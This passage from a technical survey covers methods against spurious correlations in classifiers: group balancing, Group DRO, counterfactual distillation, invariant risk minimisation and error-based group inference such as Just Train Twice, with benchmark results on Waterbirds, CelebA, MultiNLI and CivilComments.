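Idrissi and colleagues compared the four schemes with ERM and Group DRO on all four standard benchmarks. They tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method on each benchmark, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The mean worst-group accuracies on the test sets, in per cent, were:

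| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Subsampling by class | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Reweighting by class | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Reweighting by group | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

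Group balancing gains about five points over well-tuned ERM. Group DRO has the highest mean, but its lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three benchmarks it averages 81.3%, the same as group reweighting and slightly below group subsampling at 82.2%. Those differences mean little given standard deviations of up to 3.7 points. MultiNLI is also the only benchmark where Idrissi and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the three methods that use group labels.

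Subsampling and reweighting by group score similarly only when the models are tuned. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only models with weak regularisation and no early stopping, group reweighting lost 12 points on average and group subsampling lost 1.5. The theory predicts this difference, and the result is the best evidence that the theory applies to ordinary deep networks on realistic data. Subsampling was also faster, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch compared with 33 for group reweighting.

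Reweighting with early stopping may work partly because it resembles subsampling. The best group-reweighted model on Waterbirds stopped training after three epochs. With 4,795 draws per epoch, it would have trained on each image of a waterbird on land about 64 times, but never on about a third of the images of landbirds on land.

MultiNLI is the exception, and Idrissi and colleagues think this is because its spurious correlation is mild. Few of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a network has to learn other features to classify the rest. Breaking the correlation therefore gains little, and balancing limits how much the network learns from the data. Group subsampling keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, and reweighting that stops after two epochs restricts the network in a similar way. Group DRO can adjust its weights to the size of the problem and use all the data.

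This account is a conjecture, and only one hand-picked pair of sentences illustrates it directly. In the first sentence, a person remembers who brought the coffee, and in the second, the same person has forgotten. Group DRO correctly classified the pair as a contradiction, apparently by using the word "remembering", but the two group-balanced models misclassified it.

### When balancing the classes harms the worst group

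Class balancing needs no group labels in training, but in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, subsampling by class did worse than ERM. They suggest subsampling may discard the few examples of the worst group. That could explain the drop on Waterbirds, where subsampling cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. It doesn't explain the much larger drop on CivilComments, at least in the version with four groups, where every group would keep more than 11,000 comments.

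LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the effect of subsampling by class depends on which class contains the small group. In Waterbirds, the larger class contains a small group, landbirds on water, and subsampling by class lowered worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, the only small group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class, and subsampling by class raised worst-group accuracy. It keeps all 1,387 blond men and increases their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%.

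Reweighting by class can also fail when training runs long. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks until the networks fitted the data almost perfectly, about three times longer than usual on CelebA. On CelebA and CivilComments, where the class imbalance is greatest, worst-group accuracy under reweighting rose at first and then collapsed to about the level of no balancing at all. This happened whether they drew the smaller class more often or multiplied its loss. They attribute the collapse to overfitting. In CelebA, each blond man counts nearly six times as much as each person who isn't blond, and over a long run the network memorises the few blond men in the data. Careful early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, which may be why Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned the stopping point, got good results from the same scheme.

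LaBonte and colleagues propose discarding examples from the larger class until it is, for instance, two or three times the size of the smaller one, then reweighting what remains. The network trains on more of the larger class than under full subsampling and repeats the smaller class less than under full reweighting. This mixture did best on Waterbirds (81.1%, with a ratio of 2:1) and CivilComments (77.6%, with 3:1), while full subsampling did best on CelebA (74.1%). These figures come from three runs without early stopping, so they are not comparable with those in the table.

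Balancing also changed the effect of network size. Larger pretrained networks generally did better on the worst group when trained with a suitable form of class balancing, but with the wrong form or none, the extra size made no difference or worsened performance on that group.

Even with balanced classes, the minority group's representations within a class were almost always more spread out along their main direction than the majority group's. The class with the largest difference in spread usually also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups, so unequal group sizes may not be the only reason some groups are harder to classify.

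### When balanced groups are not enough

Worst-group accuracy is only an indirect measure of reliance. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested more directly whether group balancing removes it. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or larger than 5, with a strip of red or blue noise at the top of each image. When the colour mostly matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 38.0% on test data without the correlation, and a probe recovered the colour from the network's representation 99.6% of the time. After group balancing, worst-group accuracy was 83.6% and the probe did no better than guessing, so the network no longer encoded the colour in a form the probe could find.

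Balancing the colours failed in one variant of the data, where a green cross in the left or right corner also correlated with the label. The cross still correlated with the label after balancing, and accuracy on uncorrelated test data was 64.7% overall and 55.5% on the worst group. Someone who knew about the cross could balance it too, but each additional attribute divides the data into smaller groups.

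In another variant, the strip's color depended on both the attribute and the label. It was red if both had their first value and blue otherwise. Even with the groups balanced, a red strip always meant the first label. On test data where the strip's color was independent of the label, the worst group's accuracy was zero. Equal group sizes guarantee that the recorded attribute does not predict the label, but the network is trained on pixels, which can carry a mixture of the attribute and the label.

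Balancing can also discard useful information. The kind of bird in a photograph determines what the pixels look like, but in other tasks the input determines the label, as when readers judge a product review helpful because of what it says. Schrouff and colleagues show that in these tasks, balancing can remove the reliance but leave the model less accurate than it could be. They added one of two endings to common words in Amazon reviews as the spurious feature. Switching from class balancing to group balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9%, but lowered overall accuracy on the training distribution from 65.8% to 57.4%. For such tasks, they recommend training without balancing and penalizing dependence between the model's prediction and the spurious feature.

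### Generating the missing examples

Image generators can produce new minority examples, as an alternative to discarding majority examples or repeating minority ones. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) describes a way to do this without group labels. It relies on the observation that pretrained image models tend to give similar representations to pictures that share conspicuous features, such as a water background.

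The method encodes the training images with CLIP, a model trained on images and text, and groups similar images within each class into clusters. It assigns each cluster a new artificial word, then adapts the image generator Stable Diffusion to the dataset using prompts that combine the class name with the cluster's word. The word comes to represent what the images in the cluster share. On Waterbirds, two of the learned words corresponded to birds on the wrong background, and each came from a cluster of only 25 images.

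Next, the method merges words with nearly the same meaning into clusters and generates as many images as the training set contains, choosing rare clusters more often than common ones. Ordinary training on the original and generated images combined raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 49.8% on CelebA. Adding the same number of images from the unadapted generator, prompted only with the class name, lowered worst-group accuracy to 70.5% on Waterbirds and 44.1% on CelebA. In these tests, more data helped only when it supplied the kinds of images the training set lacked, though each figure comes from a single random seed.

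The gains are modest, partly because the original images remain in the training set. Even if the generated half were perfectly balanced, the background would match the bird in about 72% of the combined Waterbirds images. Rare clusters can also reflect something harmless, such as an unusual pose. Luo and colleagues score much higher, 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, by generating a second, balanced set of images and retraining only the network's last layer on it, a technique covered below.

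### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

A more targeted approach uses the trained classifier to find which images the training data lacks. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced this approach, and Bender, Delzer and colleagues developed it further in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025). A counterfactual here is an image altered as little as possible to change the classifier's answer.

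Take a hair-colour classifier that relies on gender. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each training image, such as a photograph of a blond woman, choose a different label, here "not blond".
2. Alter the image until the classifier gives that label. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, keeps the result realistic. Because the classifier associates men with "not blond", the result may be a blond man.
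3. Show the original and the altered image to a teacher, who decides whether the true label has changed. The teacher can be a person who knows the subject or a more reliable classifier.
4. If the hair is still blond, the counterfactual is false. Add it to the training data with the original label, "blond".
5. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged data and repeat.

The false counterfactuals are useful because they combine the original label with the other value of the spurious feature, which gives the minority groups the images they lack. If the hair has changed colour, the counterfactual is true. The 2023 version added these images too, with their new label. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* explains that later versions discard them because they usually fall into the majority groups and would increase the imbalance.

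Ordinary validation data share the spurious correlation, so Bender and colleagues decide when to stop using the proportion of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true. This proportion rises as the classifier's basis for separating the classes gets closer to the teacher's.

Counterfactual distillation can work even when the minority groups are empty. If CelebA had no blond men, group reweighting would have no examples of them to weight, and group subsampling would have to cut every group to zero. Counterfactual distillation could still start from the blond women and change their gender, because the generator has learned what men look like from those who aren't blond. If gender and hair colour always go together, the photographs alone don't determine which one defines the label. The teacher supplies that information, and Bender and colleagues report that the method remained effective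 with a perfect correlation. When they replaced the teacher with random answers on a simple artificial dataset, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

The teacher is also the main practical difficulty. A person may have to judge thousands of image pairs, and Bender and colleagues tested human teachers only on the artificial dataset of grey squares on grey backgrounds. In most experiments the teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, which someone who needs the method is unlikely to have. The image-altering step must also change one recognisable feature at a time, because a classifier's answer can also flip in response to faint noise that gives the teacher no useful information. With an older technique for this step, the retrained classifier was no better than the original on two of three datasets. Tasks with many classes are harder because each counterfactual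 tests the boundary between only two of them, so more images must be generated and judged.

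## How do training objectives that protect the worst group work?

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weight of each group during training, giving more to the groups on which the network is doing worst. Rebalancing, by contrast, fixes these weights in advance. Sagawa and colleagues developed the standard version of Group DRO. It requires a group label for every training example, but the trained classifier doesn't need group labels to make predictions.

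### The objective and the algorithm

Let L_g(θ) be the average training loss on group g of a network with parameters θ. ERM minimises the sum of p_g · L_g(θ), where p_g is the group's share of the data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so their loss hardly affects the total. Group DRO instead minimises

max_g L_g(θ),

the loss of the worst group.

The method's name comes from an equivalent form of this objective. Suppose nobody knows in what proportions the groups will appear when the classifier is in use. The worst possible mixture consists entirely of the worst group, because an average of several losses cannot exceed the largest of them. Minimising the worst group's loss is therefore the same as solving

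min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g · L_g(θ),

where the group weights q_g are non-negative and add up to 1. The network adjusts θ to lower the loss while the algorithm adjusts q to raise it.

An earlier algorithm picked out the group with the highest average loss at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. Theirs shifts the weights gradually. All groups start with equal weight, and each step goes as follows:

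1. Draw a group at random, with equal chances, and then an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η is a step size.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, scaled by its group's new weight.

In practice, each step uses a batch of examples. If a batch covers four groups and η is 1, one update might look like this:

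| Group | Old weight | Loss | e^loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.25 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.14 |

If the losses stayed the same, group C's weight would reach 0.68 after a second update and 0.95 after a fifth. With a step size of 0.1, the first update would raise it only to 0.27. In practice, group C's loss falls because the gradient steps now concentrate on that group. The weights also depend on past losses, since repeated multiplication makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the group's accumulated loss. Group C therefore keeps a high weight until other groups have had higher losses for a while.

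Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, which have no local minima other than the global one, the gap between their algorithm's worst-group loss and the lowest achievable worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, whose losses are not convex. The algorithm adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

### Why Group DRO needs regularisation

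Sagawa and colleagues first trained networks with the usual settings until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. They then tried two forms of regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training data. One was a much stronger penalty on large parameters, 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. The other was early stopping, after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, were:

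| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: Group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: Group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To near-zero loss | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

On CelebA, Group DRO did no better than ERM when trained to near-zero loss, but with early stopping its worst-group test accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 25.0% for ERM. As with fixed weights, the objective loses its effect once the network fits every training example, because the worst group's loss is then close to zero too. The Group DRO network trained to near-zero loss classified every blond man in the training data correctly, but only 41.1% of the worst group in the test data.

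A regularised network cannot fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Under the strong penalty, ERM's training accuracy on the worst CelebA group was 40.4%, while Group DRO's was at least 93.4% on every group. Regularisation also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of Group DRO's advantage carried over to new photographs. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help, and only early stopping did.

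Waterbirds fits this account less well. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly at near-zero loss, but Group DRO was 17 points ahead on this dataset. The group weights may have had a lasting effect on what the network learned before its training loss approached zero. Even so, regularisation added another 8 to 9 points.

The table also overstates Group DRO's advantage over ERM, because its settings help Group DRO but make ERM worse. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, ERM reached 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues ran a wider search and got ERM results much closer to these Group DRO figures.

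Group DRO can also become unstable in long training runs. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) found that its worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds fluctuated after about 100 epochs, while its training accuracy stayed close to 100%. The paper suggests applying Group DRO only to the network's last layer, which has too few parameters to memorise much.

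### Allowing for small groups

Regularisation doesn't narrow the gap between training and test accuracy equally for every group. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Equal training losses would therefore lead to unequal test losses. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues add a term that depends on the number of training examples n_g in the group:

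min_θ max_g [ L_g(θ) + C/√n_g ].

The square root comes from standard theoretical bounds on overfitting, which shrink at roughly this rate as the data grow. The user tunes the constant C on validation data. On Waterbirds the best value was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjusted losses of the two groups are therefore equal only when the network's training loss is about 0.23 lower on the waterbirds than on the landbirds.

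The added term works by raising the small group's weight q_g. It doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it doesn't directly change the gradient for any example. In ERM it would be a constant and wouldn't affect training.

The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, where the gaps were already more even. Setting C to 4 on Waterbirds overcompensated, so the small groups did better but the large ones did worse.

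Both the original objective and the adjusted one assume that the training examples in a group are a fair sample of it. This assumption is doubtful when a group has 56 images, which may include few gulls, or none photographed from behind. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) extends Group DRO to guard against shifts within a group as well as changes in the groups' proportions. A robust method minimizes the worst loss over a collection of data distributions, called the ambiguity set. In Group DRO, this set contains every mixture of the training groups. Jo and colleagues also let each group's examples move a limited distance in the network's representation, and train against the worst such movement.

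If z(x) is the representation just before the last layer, the objective becomes

min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g · (average over group g of max ℓ(z′, y)), with z′ no further than ε/√n_g from z(x).

Here ℓ(z′, y) is the loss when the last layer receives z′ instead of z(x). Strictly, this is an upper bound on the intended loss, because some points near z(x) may not correspond to any real image. Each training step first moves the representation in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back if it exceeds the permitted distance. It then updates the group's weight using this higher loss, and finally updates the network.

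The permitted distance shrinks with group size at the same rate as Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment, so a waterbird on land may move about eight times as far as a landbird on land. But the movement changes what the network learns from each example, whereas the size adjustment changes only the group's weight. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary Group DRO. (A later section compares the two methods on data with shifts inside a group.)

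Group DRO also depends on someone choosing the right groups. To test this, Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA without the gender label. They instead formed 64 groups from hair colour, an attribute related to gender (wearing lipstick), and four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty. The groups can therefore be fairly imprecise, at least if one of the recorded attributes is closely related to the spurious one.

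### Why fixed weights may not be enough

Group DRO ends up giving each group some weight. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, there are always fixed weights that can produce the same model when used from the start of training. They also give a counterexample for non-convex losses, with two training examples and a single parameter θ between 0 and 1.

In this example, the Group DRO solution θ* has a worst-case loss of 0.6. Two other settings, θ₁ and θ₂, each do well on one of the examples but have a loss of 1 on the other. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the loss on the favoured example is zero and that θ* has a loss of 0.6 on both. If the first example has weight w and the second has 1 − w, the weighted losses are:

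- 0.6 at θ*
- 1 − w at θ₁
- w at θ₂

At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or less, so one of the lopsided settings always has a lower weighted loss than θ*, and no choice of weights makes θ* the minimum.

This couldn't happen with convex losses. On each example, the loss at the midpoint between θ₁ and θ₂ would be at most the average of the losses at those two points, which is 0.5. The midpoint would then have a lower worst-case loss than θ*.

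Even when suitable weights exist, they depend on the solution, so finding them is as hard as solving the Group DRO problem itself. Practitioners therefore use simple rules such as reweighting by group. Sagawa and colleagues, who call this upweighting, compared it with ERM and Group DRO after tuning all three. Worst-group accuracies were:

| Benchmark | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
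| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the image benchmarks, upweighting provides most of the benefit. On MultiNLI, upweighting did slightly worse than ERM, while Group DRO gained 11 points. The smallest MultiNLI group is entailment pairs with a negation word, and upweighting draws it about 23 times as often as ordinary training would. Sagawa and colleagues think this overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO would reduce the group's weight once its loss had fallen.

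The MultiNLI result shows only that one common choice of weights failed. On the image benchmarks, Group DRO also had an extra setting to tune, the constant C in the size adjustment. But the MultiNLI runs did not use that adjustment, and Idrissi and colleagues found a similar lead for Group DRO on that dataset, so its advantage there is fairly well established.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Group DRO requires someone to identify and label the spurious attribute. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method, IRM, that requires only data from several sources, or environments, such as different hospitals or countries. The idea is that a spurious correlation is likely to vary between environments, while the relation between the core feature and the label stays the same. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's,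 the difference is a sign that grass is spurious.

IRM trains a representation Φ for which the same classifier w is the best one in every environment. A representation that includes the grass doesn't meet this condition, because the best classifier would rely on grass more heavily in the second country than in the first. IRM minimizes the total loss among the representations that do meet it.

Searching for such a representation directly is very hard, because checking each candidate means solving a separate training problem in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version called IRMv1. The network outputs a score Φ(x), and an imaginary classifier multiplies the score by a number w, fixed at 1. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, IRMv1 minimises

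Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative is zero when making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment. λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary loss.

Arjovsky and colleagues' main test of the penalty was Colored MNIST, where the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is below 5. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a network that recognises every digit correctly can reach only 75% accuracy. Each image is red or green, and the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. At test time it matches only 10% of the time.

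Let the label, colour and digit class each be +1 or −1, and let the loss be half the squared error. A predictor that outputs a multiple of the colour has the lowest loss when the multiple is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. If the multiple is 0.7 in both, the derivatives are +0.07 and −0.07, so the penalty is λ × 0.0098. For the digit class, the best multiple is 0.5 in both environments, so a predictor that uses it has no penalty. But the colour predictor has a lower ordinary loss, 0.51 in total compared with 0.75, so the digit predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ is above about 24.

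With a small neural network, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% at test time. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test time. A network trained on greyscale versions of the images, which could not use colour, reached 73.0% at test time.

Arjovsky and colleagues also argue that robust objectives cannot solve this kind of problem. They prove that, under certain conditions, the solution that minimises the worst environment's loss is a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of a weighted average of the environments' losses. In any weighted mixture of the two training environments, the colour matches the label between 80% and 90% of the time, so it still helps predict the label. This is a good objection to treating environments as groups, but it is weaker when each group combines a label with a spurious attribute, as in Waterbirds, because some mixtures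 of those groups contain no correlation between the two.

### Objections to IRM

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied how many environments IRM needs. They assumed unlimited data and features whose averages depend on the label. When the input is a linear mixture of the features, IRM finds the right classifier if there are more environments than spurious features. With fewer environments, its best solution always uses some spurious features.

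IRM can mistake a combination of spurious features for an invariant one when their changes cancel out. Suppose the background has an average of 2 (times the label) in the first environment and 1 in the second, while the lighting has averages of 1 and 2. Their sum has an average of 3 in both environments, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both, and IRM would treat the sum as invariant. A third environment in which both averages were 1 would show that it isn't, because the sum would then have an average of 2. Photographs probably have far more spurious features than there are environments to train on.

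For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that incurs almost no IRMv1 penalty but still fails on new data. It uses only the core features on inputs that resemble those from the training environments, and all the features on other inputs. In high dimensions, the penalty is tiny because almost no training examples fall into the second group. But most inputs from a sufficiently different environment do, and if the spurious correlation has reversed there, accuracy falls close to zero. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and that the objective hardly penalises it, but it doesn't show that training would find it.

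IRMv1 also tests for much less than IRM requires. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses a simplified version of Colored MNIST in which the digit class matches the label 90% of the time, while the colour matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. The ideal form of IRM ignores the colour, but the practical form accepts a predictor that uses both digit class and colour, because its scores need no rescaling in either environment. When the colour matched only 10% of the time, the losses were 0.18 for ideal IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for practical IRM. More environments of the same kind would not help. However, all three predictors give the same answers in this example and differ only in confidence, so their accuracies are identical.

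The penalty can also be close to zero when a network uses spurious features. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) gives a theorem suggesting that IRMv1 may fail to exclude these features when the training environments are very similar and the features allow a low loss. Similarly, once an overparameterised network fits every example in every environment with large margins, rescaling its scores hardly changes the loss, whichever features it uses. IRM then loses its effect for much the same reason as Group DRO does.

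The best-known empirical criticism is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM. They compared ERM with eight other methods on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks and testing each on an environment left out of its training. No method beat ERM by more than a percentage point on average. When they chose the settings using held-out data from the training environments, IRM averaged 66.0% accuracy and ERM 67.0%.

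When settings were chosen this way, IRM lost its advantage on Colored MNIST, scoring 51.8% compared with 52.0% for ERM. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Using colour improves accuracy in the training environments, so choosing settings with data from those environments favours ones under which the penalty has little effect. Someone using IRM in practice would usually have only data from the training environments.

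These averages are weaker evidence about spurious correlations in particular. In the other six datasets, the environments differ mainly in how the images look, for instance photographs and cartoons, and probably not in how any feature relates to the label. A method designed to detect changing correlations therefore has little to detect in them. Group DRO, with each environment as a group, didn't beat ERM on average either.

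### When IRM does work

Later work suggests that IRM's results depend heavily on how the environments differ. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed this for normally distributed features. If the spurious features behave identically in all the environments, it may be impossible to identify the invariant features even with unlimited data. If the spurious features' behaviour does differ, doubling the number of environments halves the number of examples needed from each, and doubling the size of the differences cuts it to a quarter. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones, provided the differences affect all the spurious features.

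Zhou and colleagues also construct problems in which an exhaustive search could find the invariant feature from a reasonable amount of data, but no efficient algorithm could. This is a worst-case result, and it depends on the unproven assumption that a related search problem is hard. Still, it means that some of IRM's failures may have a cause other than a badly designed penalty.

The strongest recent evidence in IRM's favour comes from text. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested it on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They produced the spurious correlation in three ways:

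- inserting words that depend on the label
- inserting words that depend on a hidden factor that also affects the label
- selecting examples so that an existing feature goes with the label

In the first and third cases, the feature agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. In all three cases, the correlation was reversed at test time. IRM beat ERM on the reversed data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data.

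This set-up avoids several of the problems above. The environments differ by design in the strength of one known correlation. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the language model frozen and trained only a linear layer on its 768 activations, using at least 35,000 examples per environment. A layer that small cannot memorise the training set, so the penalty remains effective. Their results show that IRMv1 can remove several kinds of spurious correlation under these conditions, but not that it would do so when training a whole network.

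IRM is less reliable with natural environments. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on MultiNLI in which IRM helped little when the environments were text genres, such as fiction or telephone conversations. It helped more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Building such environments requires knowing the spurious feature, which removes much of IRM's practical advantage over Group DRO.

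## What can be done when nobody has labelled the groups?

Group DRO and group balancing need a group label for every training example, and IRM needs data already divided into suitable environments. To avoid this work, researchers have tried to infer the groups. Most methods either assume that the examples an ordinary network gets wrong probably belong to minority groups, or cluster the examples using the network's internal activations or explanations of its predictions.

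### Why mistakes point to the minority groups

A network that relies on the background misclassifies birds on the wrong background. If training stops before the network memorises these exceptions, many of its errors on the training set should come from the minority groups.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for this. Suppose the background matches the label in a share ρ of the training images, and the network's answer follows the background in all but a share ε of each group. The network then misclassifies a share ε of the majority examples and 1 − ε of the minority examples, so the minority groups make up

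(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

of all errors. With ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, and ε = 0.02, this comes to 72%, although the minority groups are only 5% of the data. The share falls quickly if the network follows the background less closely. With ε = 0.1, it is 32%.

### Just Train Twice

The best-known method based on this idea is Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, introduced. It has four steps:

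1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs, T.
2. Collect all the training examples it misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second network on this new set with ERM.

The method is sensitive to T. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when T was between 40 and 60 epochs but dropped when T was much smaller or larger. A network that trains for too long memorises the minority examples, so few errors are left to collect.

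The error set mixes minority examples with many majority ones. On Waterbirds, it included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. The figures Liu and colleagues report for the other groups imply about 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and only 4 landbirds on land. More than half of the errors therefore came from a majority group, waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues think this is due to class imbalance, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds.

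JTT can still weaken the correlation considerably. If each of these errors appears 50 times in the new training set, the background matches the bird in about 65% of the images, down from 95%. The waterbirds on water in the error set also help. When Liu and colleagues removed them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced every error with a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy hardly changed (86%). The method therefore seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups, and which examples it repeats from each group matters little.

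Compared with ERM, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments. On average, this closed 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. Average accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 7.6 points.

Most of JTT's advantage disappeared when Idrissi and colleagues gave every method the same tuning budget. JTT then had a mean worst-group accuracy of 74.1% over the four benchmarks, compared with 73.5% for ERM and 76.2% for reweighting by class, which also needs no group labels in training. JTT also took nearly twice as long per epoch as either of the other two methods.

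### Other methods that infer the groups

CVaR DRO, an alternative to JTT, keeps updating the set of difficult examples during training. It minimises the average loss on whichever fraction of the examples currently has the highest loss. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, it did worse than JTT on all four benchmarks. On Waterbirds, the examples it emphasised kept changing, and at times they included as little as 20% of the worst group. JTT also did worse with frequent updates. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues recomputed the error set every 10 epochs and 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50.

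Learning from Failure, which slightly predates JTT, trains two networks together and deliberately biases one of them. The biased network's loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with cross-entropy, this multiplies an example's influence on training by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 32%. The biased network's training therefore concentrates on examples whose correct label it already gives a high probability.

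The other network weights each example by

biased network's cross-entropy / (sum of both networks' cross-entropies).

In Learning from Failure, suppose the debiased network gives every correct label a probability of 0.5. If the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 for a waterbird on land and 0.95 for a waterbird on water, the two images get weights of 0.77 and 0.07. The method reached 78.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 77.2% on the worst CelebA group, lower than JTT on both.

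Correct-n-Contrast starts the same way as JTT, but it uses the first network's answers to change the second network's representations. Its contrastive loss pulls the representations of some pairs of images together and pushes others apart. For example, a waterbird that the first network classified correctly and one it got wrong probably have different backgrounds, so the loss pulls their representations together. A waterbird and a landbird that the first network both called waterbirds probably share a background, so the loss pushes their representations apart.

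Spread Spurious Attribute trains a second model on a small set of examples with group labels, then uses it to estimate the group labels of the rest (reviewed in *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025). It doesn't rely on a classifier's mistakes. A robust training method can then use the estimates in place of real group labels.

### Clustering heatmaps

A network may classify an image correctly for the wrong reason, and its mistakes don't show this. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) looks for such cases by grouping images according to what the network used to classify them. It comes from Lapuschkin and colleagues, whose study of the horse photographs with source tags appeared earlier. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes the procedure:

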